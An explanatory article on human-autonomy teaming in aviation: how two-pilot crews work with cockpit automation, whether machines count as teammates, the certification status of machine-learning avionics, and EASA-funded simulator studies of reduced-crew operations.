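# Human-autonomy teaming in aviation: who is in the team, how its members work together, and who answers for shared decisions

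## How flight crews and cockpit automation work today

Human-autonomy teaming in aviation is the study and design of flights that people and machines complete together, where the machines can choose some of their own actions and each side depends on the other's work. It draws on psychology, software engineering and safety regulation, as well as ethics and law, because someone has to answer for shared decisions that go wrong. Most proposals for such teams start from how airliners fly now, with two pilots, a good deal of automation, and people on the ground who plan the flight and keep it clear of other traffic.

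### One flight, from dispatch to landing

Well before an airline flight boards, a dispatcher in an operations centre chooses its route and fuel load based on weather, winds at altitude and congestion. Some dispatchers now have machine-learning tools that compare routes faster than older planning software, according to *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* in the trade magazine Military Aerospace, but a person still chooses the route. The captain reviews the plan and may ask for more fuel or reject it. In the United States, an airline flight may not leave until the captain and dispatcher both agree that it can go safely.

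The captain commands the aircraft, and the first officer, who is also qualified to fly it, is second in command. On each flight, either pilot can be the pilot flying, who controls the flight path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who checks, works the radio and challenges anything that looks wrong. They usually swap roles between flights, so a captain spends about half of a career monitoring a junior colleague.

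Suppose the first officer is flying. A tower controller clears the aircraft for take-off, and as it accelerates the captain reads out speeds. One of them, V1, is the last speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. Past V1 they take off even if an engine has failed. When the captain calls "rotate", the first officer raises the nose. The captain retracts the landing gear when the first officer asks, and soon afterwards the first officer switches on the autopilot.

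During the climb, controllers, each responsible for a block of airspace, give headings and altitudes over the radio. The captain repeats every instruction, the controller listens for mistakes, and the first officer sets the new value on the autopilot panel. In cruise, the two pilots watch fuel, engines and weather. If storms build ahead, the dispatcher may send a revised route, which the pilots must clear with the controller. Before the descent, the first officer briefs the approach, including the height at which they must see the runway and what they will do if they can't (climb away and try again, or go elsewhere). The first officer lands, most often by hand, and the captain typically taxies to the gate.

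Authority is the power to carry out an action or make a decision take effect. At many airlines only the captain may abandon a take-off, so a first officer who notices a warning at 90 knots while flying can announce it but cannot order the stop. Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, and it can refer to the duty of a role, moral responsibility or legal liability. If the first officer lets the speed drop too low on the approach and the captain says nothing, the captain has failed in the duty of a pilot monitoring without touching the controls. As commander, the captain is also answerable for the whole flight.

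### Crew resource management

Airlines did not always train junior crew members to speak up. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the aircraft's systems, warned him that another fifteen minutes would leave them very low on fuel, but the captain carried on. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board. US investigators faulted the captain for neglecting the fuel and his crew's warnings, and the other two cockpit crew members for either not grasping the danger or not getting it across to him.

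The captain lost what psychologists call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The DC-8's gauges showed how much fuel was left, but the captain did not work out how many minutes of flight that allowed, or realize that the fuel would run out before he reached the runway.

The Portland accident followed others of the same kind, including the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In 1979 NASA held a workshop on how crews use the people and information around them, and in 1981 United began training its pilots accordingly. This became crew resource management, the training and practice by which crews share information, challenge errors and use every available resource. Captains learn to ask whether anyone has doubts before they commit to a decision. First officers learn to press a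 concern in steps, first asking a question, then stating the problem directly, then proposing an action and, as a last resort, taking the controls.

Much of this work consists of small routines. Suppose a controller clears the flight down to 5,000 feet. The captain reads back "five thousand", but the first officer, busy with the approach, dials in 4,000. Procedure requires the first officer to state the new value and the captain to confirm it from the display before either moves on. The captain sees 4,000, remembers that the clearance was for 5,000 and says so, and the first officer corrects the setting while the aircraft is still thousands of feet above the cleared altitude.

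The check works because the captain hears the instruction independently. If both pilots mishear it the same way, only the controller listening to the readback can catch the error. ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026), a Finnish report on speech-recognition software for air traffic control, attributes some dangerous situations to pilots mishearing instructions or repeating them wrongly. The software, from the German company Rohde & Schwarz, compares the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback and flags a mismatch.

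### From five people to two

A long-range airliner around 1950 could have five people on its flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines dropped the radio operator when clearer voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. They dropped the navigator around 1970, as they fitted inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own accelerations. The flight engineer, who managed engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure, lasted longest on the big jets.

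Short-haul jets such as the DC-9 flew with two pilots from 1965. On larger aircraft, the need for a third crew member was both a technical question and a labour dispute until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the coming generation of airliners. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024) slightly simplifies this history by crediting the digital computing of the 1980s with ending the need for flight engineers. As crews shrank, machines took over most of the departing members' continuous work, and the remaining pilots took on the rest, including noticing when a machine had gone wrong. Manufacturers and regulators have since studied having only one pilot at the controls for part of a flight, which pilots' unions oppose.

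### What the automation decides

The autopilot has the narrowest job. A pilot sets a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent, and the autopilot adjusts the control surfaces many times a second to reach and hold it. The autothrottle does the same for engine power. Neither system chooses the target, so if a pilot selects an altitude below the top of a nearby hill, the autopilot will descend towards that altitude, and the crew or a separate terrain-warning system must catch the mistake.

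The flight management system, one level above the autopilot, is a computer with a database of waypoints, runways and procedures. The crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds, and it calculates the path, economical speeds, the fuel left at each point and where to begin the descent. It can then send targets to the autopilot for hours. The crew still have to judge whether the route makes sense. If they mistype a waypoint and the entry matches a different one in the database, the system will calculate a path to the wrong place.

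The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, is unusual because it gives the pilots orders. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies, which include altitude, to estimate how soon two aircraft will meet. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the gap keeps closing, it tells them to climb or descend, and the units in the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends. On most airliners the pilot flying then disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, though on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it. Crews must obey TCAS even if a controller has just told them the opposite, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. TCAS does not order turns, and it cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

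### Rules, learning and autonomy

All of these systems are rule-based. Engineers specify how the software must respond to each kind of input, and programmers code that logic. With machine learning, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, engineers instead train a model on a large collection of data. The model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in the data, without anyone writing out the individual decisions.

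The usual methods of checking aviation software do not work well for neural networks, which are models built from many simple connected units. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 percent and prove almost nothing. Engineers also cannot trace one of the network's numerical weights back to a written requirement, as they can with a line of code.

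The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and it plans to start with learned AI. A frozen network of the kind regulators are now considering does not change in flight, and it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The hard part is showing how it will behave on inputs unlike any in its training data.

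A system can have a lot of autonomy and little learning, or the reverse. Automation carries out a task that people have specified, while autonomy is the freedom to choose between courses of action without a new command, and the difference is one of degree. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have approved an emergency landing system made by the avionics company Garmin for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. According to AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, the system starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has become inactive. It then selects an airport based on weather, terrain and fuel, sends messages to controllers, lands, and shuts down the engine. It makes nearly every choice that a captain would for the rest of that flight, yet nothing in the description requires a trained model. *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped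 Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the Phenom 300EV, a light business jet, obtained certification with the same kind of system in August 2026.

PilotEye, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean, is nearly the reverse, because it uses a trained neural network that has almost no freedom to act. A camera films the sky ahead, and the network picks out gliders, birds and parachutes, including those that send no radio signal. It then alerts the pilot, who decides whether to turn.

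CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight in a Cessna Caravan on which a system from Merlin Labs interpreted spoken instructions from a mock controller and answered in a synthetic voice. The aircraft turned to its new course after the test pilot said "Authorize".

### AI in certified cockpits at the end of 2026

As of early October 2026, there is no confirmed approval of a safety-critical machine-learning system for a civil cockpit. PilotEye, Daedalean's traffic detector, was the most likely to be approved first, but its expected approval date has slipped more than once. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow a first certification of AI that assists a human operator in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). By June 2025, PilotEye had passed two of four audits,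 and AIN (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected date. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, written after August 2025, still reported only two audits passed. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* says Soudain later suggested early 2026.

That date has passed, but the approval remains unconfirmed. The defence and drone company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, reported the price as 180 million Swiss francs, and said that work on civil aviation would continue (Destinus, 2026). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) described AI assistance to aircrew as "being explored" and named no certified airborne product. The paper surveys policy rather than listing approvals, so the omission is only weak evidence that no approval had been given, though a first approval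 would have been an obvious thing to mention.

In 2026, EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliner that warns a crew when they may not stop before the runway ends. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named this kind of runway-overrun alerting as a probable first use of AI, but it is unclear whether the approved system uses AI. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) attributes the alerts to "predictive algorithms", which could equally describe a trained model or an ordinary calculation of stopping distance.

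In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins have agreed how the company can show that the network meets the rules. The network has not yet been approved. They chose this function because its failure would have little effect on safety. Aviation software is graded from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The altitude adviser is at level D, and PilotEye is intended for level C. EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at A or B, which excludes the functions most critical to a flight.

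The European rules are still a draft. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and in September 2026 AVweb reported that the agency had not yet published its responses to the public comments. A cockpit aid called FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew organise information and compare options, was a finalist in a competition for new systems at EASA's AI conference that month. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

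## When a machine counts as a team member

Whether a cockpit machine counts as a crew member or as equipment depends on what makes a group a team, which researchers and regulators disagree about. The answer matters to engineers because pilots expect a colleague to speak up, keep track of what others are doing and ask for help, but don't expect this of equipment such as an altimeter.

### Four definitions

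One influential definition comes from a 2022 review by Thomas O'Neill, Nathan McNeese and two colleagues. Under this definition, people and machine agents in a human-autonomy team pursue a common goal and depend on each other for their tasks and for the result. Each member has a distinct role, and the people must recognise the machine as a member. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese reduces the requirements for the machine to a unique role and "a significant degree of agency", roughly the capacity to act on its own initiative.

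To judge agency, O'Neill's group borrowed a ten-level scale that ranks automation by how much a computer does on its own. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action and leaves the rest to the person. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7, it acts and reports afterwards, if at all, and at level 10, it decides and acts without involving the person. The group treats a machine as a possible teammate from level 5 upwards.

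Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, expect more of the machine. It should have some authority over its own actions, learn, and cope with situations its designers did not foresee. They illustrate the difference with a military pilot who trusts an autopilot with his life, and sets its heading much as he would choose a floor in a lift, but would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman. He can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but he has to believe that the drone will help him when he needs it.

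NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues take a similar view in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper on electric air taxis. They define a human-machine team as people and machine agents working interdependently towards a collective goal. They say a machine teammate must be free to act and decide, and able to scan and analyse its surroundings, make choices based on its goal and learn from what happens. This, they add, takes more autonomy than current systems have. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) also concludes that automated systems are not yet sophisticated enough to be true teammates.

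EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide. Level 1 AI assists a person. At Level 2, the system makes decisions automatically under human oversight, and EASA introduced the term "human-AI teaming" for this level. At Level 3, the system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

### Testing four machines

These definitions overlap on four conditions: a distinct role, interdependence, some independence of action, and a common goal. EASA's levels mostly concern the third. The machines to test against these conditions are two familiar ones, the autopilot and the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and two imagined ones. The first imagined machine is an assistant that proposes diversion airports, for example when a passenger falls ill over the ocean. The second is an agent that answers controllers, enters their instructions and works through the checklists.

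O'Neill's group asks whether a person would otherwise have to fill the machine's role. The radio agent passes this test easily, because it does much of what the pilot monitoring does now. The diversion assistant takes over part of a dispatcher's work, so it passes if it watches the options throughout the flight. If it only produces a list on request, it is closer to a reference tool such as a chart. The autopilot does not pass, because it takes over manual control while the pilot flying keeps the role. TCAS has a distinct job, but it does not pass either, because people cannot query another aircraft's transponder and so no crew member could take the job over.

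Interdependence has to mean more than heavy use. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2021) points out that a soldier may rely on a gun, a helmet and a map without forming a team with them. The autopilot needs a target from the pilot, but it takes no account of what else the pilot is doing. TCAS comes closer to interdependence, at least for the half-minute or so of an encounter. On most airliners it cannot move the aircraft, so it depends on the pilot to follow its order, and if the climb is too slow it can order a steeper one. The diversion assistant may have the fuel and weather data, but it relies on the crew to tell it how ill the passenger is. The radio agent and the pilot depend on each other for most of the flight, because the pilot acts on what the agent hears and the agent reports what the pilot intends.

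The National Academies committee asks two useful questions about independence of action: autonomy from whom, and to do what? An autopilot moves the control surfaces without anyone's approval, which would put it high on the ten-level scale, yet it does not choose where the aircraft goes. Crews must normally obey TCAS, but it reaches only level 4 because the pilot carries out its orders. On the Airbus aircraft whose autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, it would rank at level 6 or above. The scale is based on who acts, which can differ from whose decision prevails. A diversion assistant reaches level 5 if it loads the new route once the crew accept it. So does a radio agent that waits for approval, such as the Merlin Labs system, which waited for its test pilot to say "Authorize".

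A common goal is the hardest condition to check. The autopilot will follow its target even if that means flying into a hillside. TCAS is designed only to keep aircraft apart, an aim the crew shares. The diversion assistant's goal depends on what its designers set it to minimise. If it weighs the airline's costs against the distance to a hospital, it may recommend a different airport from the one the captain would choose. Lyons and colleagues require only that a machine work towards the immediate aims of the task, because teams take their overall aims from the organisation they belong to. The radio agent can meet that standard.

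The table applies each definition to the four machines. Lyons and colleagues discuss the autopilot directly, but all the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Machine | O'Neill's group | Lyons and colleagues | Neogi and colleagues | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tool | Tool | Tool | Outside the levels unless it uses AI |
| TCAS | Tool when the pilot flies the manoeuvre; arguable when the autopilot does | Tool | Tool | Outside the levels unless it uses AI |
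| Diversion assistant | Tool if it only proposes | Tool if it only proposes | Tool if it only proposes | Level 1, assistance |
| Radio and checklist agent | Teammate, if the crew see it as one | Teammate only if it can adapt to the unforeseen | Teammate only if it can also learn | Level 2, teaming, if it acts automatically under oversight |

### Where the definitions disagree

Learning is the most problematic criterion. Regulators plan to begin with frozen networks, which cannot learn from what happens on a flight. A strict reading of Lyons and Neogi would therefore exclude the first AI systems likely to reach the cockpit, however well they worked with a crew. That seems too strict, because a captain needs a teammate that responds sensibly to surprises much more than one that learns from them during the flight.

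The definitions also differ at the top of the scale. O'Neill's group sets no upper limit on agency, so a machine at level 10 could qualify if it still depended on the people around it. EASA reserves cooperation and collaboration for systems under human oversight, and stops counting a machine's work as teaming once people have little ability to intervene. EASA's limit makes more sense for a cockpit, since a machine that operates without regard to the crew is hard to describe as part of it.

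They also disagree about who decides whether a machine counts as a team member. O'Neill's group holds that a human-autonomy team exists only if the people in it recognise the machine as a member, and Lyons and colleagues place the line between automation and autonomy "in the eye of the human beholder". The same software could then be a teammate to one crew and a tool to another. This may describe people's psychology accurately, but a regulator cannot certify a product on that basis, and EASA's levels depend on what the system does.

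It is not even clear that team members must share a goal, since EASA's Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the machine only helps a person reach their own goal. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* sets a stricter standard. It defines "teaming" as the closest form of collaboration plus social bonding, and none of the four machines comes close to that.

### The argument for treating machines as teammates

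The argument has three premises. The first is that people respond socially to machines that work with them. In 1996 the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues paired people with a computer and made some of them depend on it for a shared result. Those participants saw the computer as more like themselves, rated its information as better and friendlier, and conformed to it more. Lyons and colleagues argue that close work with a machine can draw on habits of cooperation that people evolved through foraging and fighting in groups.

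The effect is not reliable, however. Studies collected in the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* show that people often find work with AI less meaningful than work with another person, and tend to regard the AI as a subordinate. In a study of single-pilot airliners, Tokadlı and Dorneich found that pilots wanted a machine partner to look human before they would readily accept it, and did not treat it as a colleague just because it could do the job.

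The second premise is that research on human teams also applies to teams of humans and machines. Human teams perform better when their members understand the task, the equipment and one another in compatible ways, which psychologists call having shared mental models. The National Academies committee cites studies of military tactical teams, which found that the most successful ones communicated clearly and took on extra tasks when someone needed help. A pilot and a radio agent would probably benefit from the same things. Neogi and colleagues accept this research as one part of a foundation, but warn against applying it directly to teams that include machines.

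Crew resource management trains junior pilots to challenge a captain despite the social risk. A machine faces no such risk, so its designers need only decide when it should speak and how insistently. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may also report uncomfortable information more readily to a machine that does not judge them, though this may be optimistic in a cockpit, where conversations are recorded.

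The third premise is that engineers who think of the machine as a teammate will design it better, because they will consider what information the pilot and the machine need about each other's plans. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues with software that planned a drone's route. People complied twice as often when the software showed its reasons for proposing a course change. This result supports including explanations in the design, though greater compliance is an improvement only when the software is right.

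The National Academies committee accepted much of this argument. It noted that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. It also conceded that current AI falls well short of being an effective teammate, and treated that standard as a goal to build towards. The committee was not disinterested, since the US Air Force Research Laboratory, where Lyons works, sponsored its report, and McNeese was a member.

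### The case for a tool

One objection to counting a machine as a team member is that it has no stake in the flight. Neogi and colleagues distinguish dependence in the work from dependence on the outcome, which exists when the team's results have consequences for the individual. A first officer who misses a warning may lose a licence or die, but the radio agent risks nothing (leaving aside whether a machine could have interests of its own). Human colleagues are cautious partly because they are in the same aircraft, and designers have to build a substitute for that caution.

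The National Academies committee replied to a related complaint, that a non-human cannot be a teammate, by pointing out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and birds. It also described how soldiers and police worked alongside search dogs and drones after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. In its view, team membership depends on what each member does, needs to know and contributes. The Surfside example illustrates roles and coordination well, but it does not answer the objection about consequences, because a drone, unlike a search dog, cannot be hurt.

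A more practical worry is misplaced trust. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom the committee quotes, doubted that designers could deliver a perfect teammate and asked whether users would be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". The committee says that others, including Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass in 2007, had made similar points. In Nass's experiment, participants thought more highly of the computer's information because they shared a result with it, but sharing a result is no evidence that the information was good. A pilot who defers to a diversion assistant for the same reason could accept a poor choice of airport.

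The committee answered that "team" does not imply equal ability or authority, and that the human should generally be in charge for ethical and practical reasons. This is a fair account of how researchers use the word, but it is less help to a tired pilot who hears a fluent voice in the headset and assumes the system understands the weather.

Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person who stays in control. Aviation law already tends toward this view. US certification rules require a large airliner's equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene, and Neogi and colleagues observe that such rules assume an aircraft is its pilots' tool. A machine that adapts and takes the initiative is harder to fit into these rules.

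In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued that engineers should deliberately design how person and machine depend on each other, rather than aim for a machine that works independently. An aircraft cleared for take-off is not free to go wherever it likes, she said, and everyone's plans in the airspace affect everyone else's, so a machine built to act alone is a poor fit. She added that such a machine leaves the human waiting for it to fail. She admits that designing for dependence is harder than designing an independent system.

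The machine teammate she described would say what it is doing and why, adapt when goals change, and recognise when it is near its limits and ask for help. It would also explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can use, much as one pilot might tell another, "I'll slow down if we hit turbulence." She suggested giving machines dull work, such as routine radio calls and broad system checks, so that pilots keep flying and maintain their skills.

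Shneiderman could accept most of that list as the specification for a very good tool. The two sides disagree about how much the machine should do without being asked. Suppose the radio agent picks up another crew's report of severe turbulence ahead. It could wait until the pilot asks about the ride, interrupt and propose a lower speed, or reduce the speed itself and then tell the pilot. Under the teammate model, the agent should at least interrupt, and most pilots would probably want it to. Letting the agent change the speed itself is much more contentious, and calling it a teammate does not settle whether it should.

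### What the JARVIS designers said

People who build these systems also have doubts. JARVIS ("Just A Rather Very Intelligent System") is an EU-funded project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova et al., 2025) describes a 25-minute workshop with twenty project practitioners, including managers, engineers and human-factors specialists. After a short presentation on teaming, the participants wrote down their concerns and those of their teams. They then split into three groups to discuss one assistant each, with a badge for the group that collected the most problems.

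Two analysts sorted about a hundred remarks into thirteen topics. Human-centred design came up most often, with fifteen mentions, mainly because participants were unsure how to present information without overwhelming the user. Trust was second, with eleven. Eight remarks were about EASA's levels, including whether the two grades of Level 2 were enough to describe teaming. Nobody raised team effectiveness or team processes, which are central to the research literature.

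Some participants questioned the aim of building an AI teammate. One asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" They described their current products as closer to "a clever tool delivering information" and said several steps remained before they had anything like a teammate. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues thought a conservative approach seemed justifiable, given how critical the tasks are and how many problems ordinary automation already causes.

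Twenty people from one project cannot represent the industry, and a contest to list problems encourages participants to list many. But some participants asked whether they wanted a machine teammate, even though the organisers had just presented teaming to the group and their written prompts assumed it by asking about "the teaming between your system and the human operator".

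## Who makes up the team: pilots, ground operators and machines

An airliner's two pilots sit side by side, and most proposals for human-autonomy teams change that arrangement. Some add a machine assistant, while others take one pilot away from the controls for part or all of the flight, or move that pilot to the ground. Drone and air-taxi companies want one person to look after several aircraft at once, and air forces want fighter pilots to lead uncrewed aircraft.

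| Team | Who is where | If a person drops out | If the machine or radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots with an assistant | Everyone in the cockpit | The other pilot takes over | The crew fly as they do today |
| One pilot in cruise (eMCO) | One pilot at the controls, one resting on board | The aircraft flies itself until the resting pilot is ready | The lone pilot copes or wakes the other |
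| One pilot throughout (SiPO) | One pilot and the automation in the cockpit | The automation has to land | The pilot has nobody to share the work |
| One pilot with a ground operator | One pilot on board, one on the ground | The ground operator or the automation has to land | The pilot is alone |
| One operator for several aircraft | Operator on the ground, no pilot on board | Every aircraft loses its supervisor | The aircraft follows a preset plan |
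| Fighter pilot with uncrewed aircraft | Pilot in one aircraft, machines in the others | The machines need a new commander or go home | The pilot loses some sensors or weapons |

Of the airline proposals, adding an automated assistant to a two-pilot crew changes the least. If a diversion assistant stops working over the ocean, the pilots still have their charts, the dispatcher and each other. The other proposals all rely on a machine, or on someone far away, for work that a second pilot does now.

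### One pilot in cruise

On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed operating some of these flights with only two pilots, one resting during cruise while the other stays alone at the controls. This is called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO).

A rest segment could begin only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no serious faults and no bad weather was expected on the route. The pilots would first discuss where they might divert. One would then leave for two to two and a half hours, including time to wake up fully and hear what had happened. If something went wrong, the pilot flying would end the segment early and call the other back.

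European crews already let one pilot rest while the other flies. Under a practice called controlled rest, a tired pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then waits another 20 before taking the controls. With extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), the pilot's absence from the controls would be planned in advance and last much longer.

EASA commissioned a study to find out whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen (2025) bring the results together in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

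### A sick passenger and a hydraulic failure

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain always rested while the junior pilot flew. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar until a researcher brought them back, about two minutes after the call. For fifteen minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess, they could watch and listen but were not supposed to act or take part in decisions.

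In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times in 35 minutes, reporting that the passenger was unwell, then unconscious, then stable, and finally having a heart attack. Four of the nine lone pilots sent for the captain after the first or second call, and the other five waited until the last call. The pilots who sent for the captain early had more time to share the work.

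The second scenario took place between Scotland and Iceland. One hydraulic system overheated while the pilot was alone, and a second failed as the captain sat down. All nine pilots called the captain after the first warning, as the procedure required.

Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The median rating for their time alone was 3.0 with the sick passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failure. Two pilots rated the hydraulic failure 10, and two rated it 0. Several said the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft. The autopilot kept working throughout.

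The lone pilots also made mistakes. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic warning, and noticed only because this set off another alarm. Another chose to divert to Lisbon without realising the airport had closed because of crosswinds. He found the error while explaining his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead.

Zon and Roelen present the Lisbon mistake as evidence of how vulnerable a pilot is when deciding alone. But in another crew, the captain had already returned when he also picked Lisbon and missed a notice about it, before the crew settled on Rabat. Two pilots can overlook the same notice, so the incident supports talking decisions through more than it supports the claim that being alone caused the error.

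In eight of the 18 runs, the junior pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. Some changes may have been matters of judgement. For example, three crews calculated their landing distance without the engines' reverse thrust, which ruled out every nearby airport and left London, about an hour further away. The researchers could not tell whether this was caution or an oversight.

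The fifteen-minute rule worked badly. Captains broke it in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones, usually by entering data or joining the decision. They were still in command of the flight and found it unnatural to watch a junior colleague handle an emergency. Junior pilots were also torn about waiting for the captain, since this could waste time when a passenger was sick or the aircraft was damaged.

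Captains generally rated their awareness of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, even just after returning. The A350's displays may have brought the captains up to date quickly, or the captains may not have known what they had missed, and self-ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Niedermeier and Buch warn that nine crews are too few to estimate how often any of these problems would occur. The experiment identified ways a lone pilot may go wrong, but it had no comparison group in which both pilots were on duty from the start, so it cannot show how much a second pilot would have helped.

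### Waking up to an engine fire

A smaller experiment let the resting pilots sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had hoped to have ten crews each fly two versions of a flight in an A320 simulator, but they struggled to find volunteers and ended up with five crews flying one version each. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

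Two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour rest segment. Their first officers slept for 99 minutes on average, and the simulated engine fire started well after they had returned to duty. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. The engine fire followed three minutes later.

The researchers found little sign of sleep inertia, the grogginess and slower thinking that follow waking, in the early fire drill. Crews took 0.9 minutes on average to press the fire button after a full rest and 1.0 minutes after a sudden awakening. Clearing the fire warning took 2.3 minutes after a full rest and 6.1 minutes after a sudden awakening, but one crew accounted for most of that gap, and the last step was not urgent.

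However, one first officer who was woken suddenly said he was not fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could. That group had only three crews, so one case is weak evidence of how common the problem would be. A fire drill is also short and well practised, so grogginess might do more harm when a pilot has to compare airports or diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Zon and Roelen cite earlier research in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes, and note that people judge their own recovery poorly.

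Fatigue in the pilot who had to stay awake was also a concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Participants arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average and could not drink coffee during the simulation. These conditions were harsher than on many real night flights, though some are similar.

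### When the lone pilot falls ill

If the pilot flying collapses, a colleague in the next seat takes over, but if that colleague is asleep elsewhere, something else has to detect the collapse, sound an alarm and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime.

Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, distinguish total from partial incapacitation, and obvious from subtle. A seizure is easy to spot, but a pilot who is short of oxygen, exhausted or preoccupied may still talk and press buttons while making bad decisions. A colleague who suspects this can check by asking the pilot a question.

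Medical incapacitation in flight is rare, at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in one US study. But in the project's survey of about 6,300 European pilots, respondents reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). The survey figure is thousands of times higher largely because it includes severe tiredness. It is at best a rough indication, because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation and reached pilots partly through their unions.

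Sensors cannot yet replace a fellow pilot in noticing incapacitation. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working, and pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes on every flight. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time in cruise. A button that the pilot must press regularly, like those in trains, would detect a pilot who had passed out, though probably not one who was confused. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but cargo flights have none. In a 1971 simulator study, fellow pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, and Zon and Roelen suggest that performance as the standard for a machine to match.

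If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Healthy pilots also use the toilet about every two hours on average, and the planned segment is longer than that. If a lone pilot cannot wait, nobody is at the controls, and the other pilot may still be half asleep.

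### What the study concluded

The research team found no existing technology or procedure that could replace the cross-check between two pilots. Software might verify predictable steps, such as whether a pilot has selected the correct engine to shut down, but it could not yet check every decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check the other decisions without help, and someone who has misread a notice may well misread it again.

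EASA states in its summary that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" "within the limits of the research" and with "the current cockpit design" as a reference. The agency lists five problem areas: incapacitation monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs.

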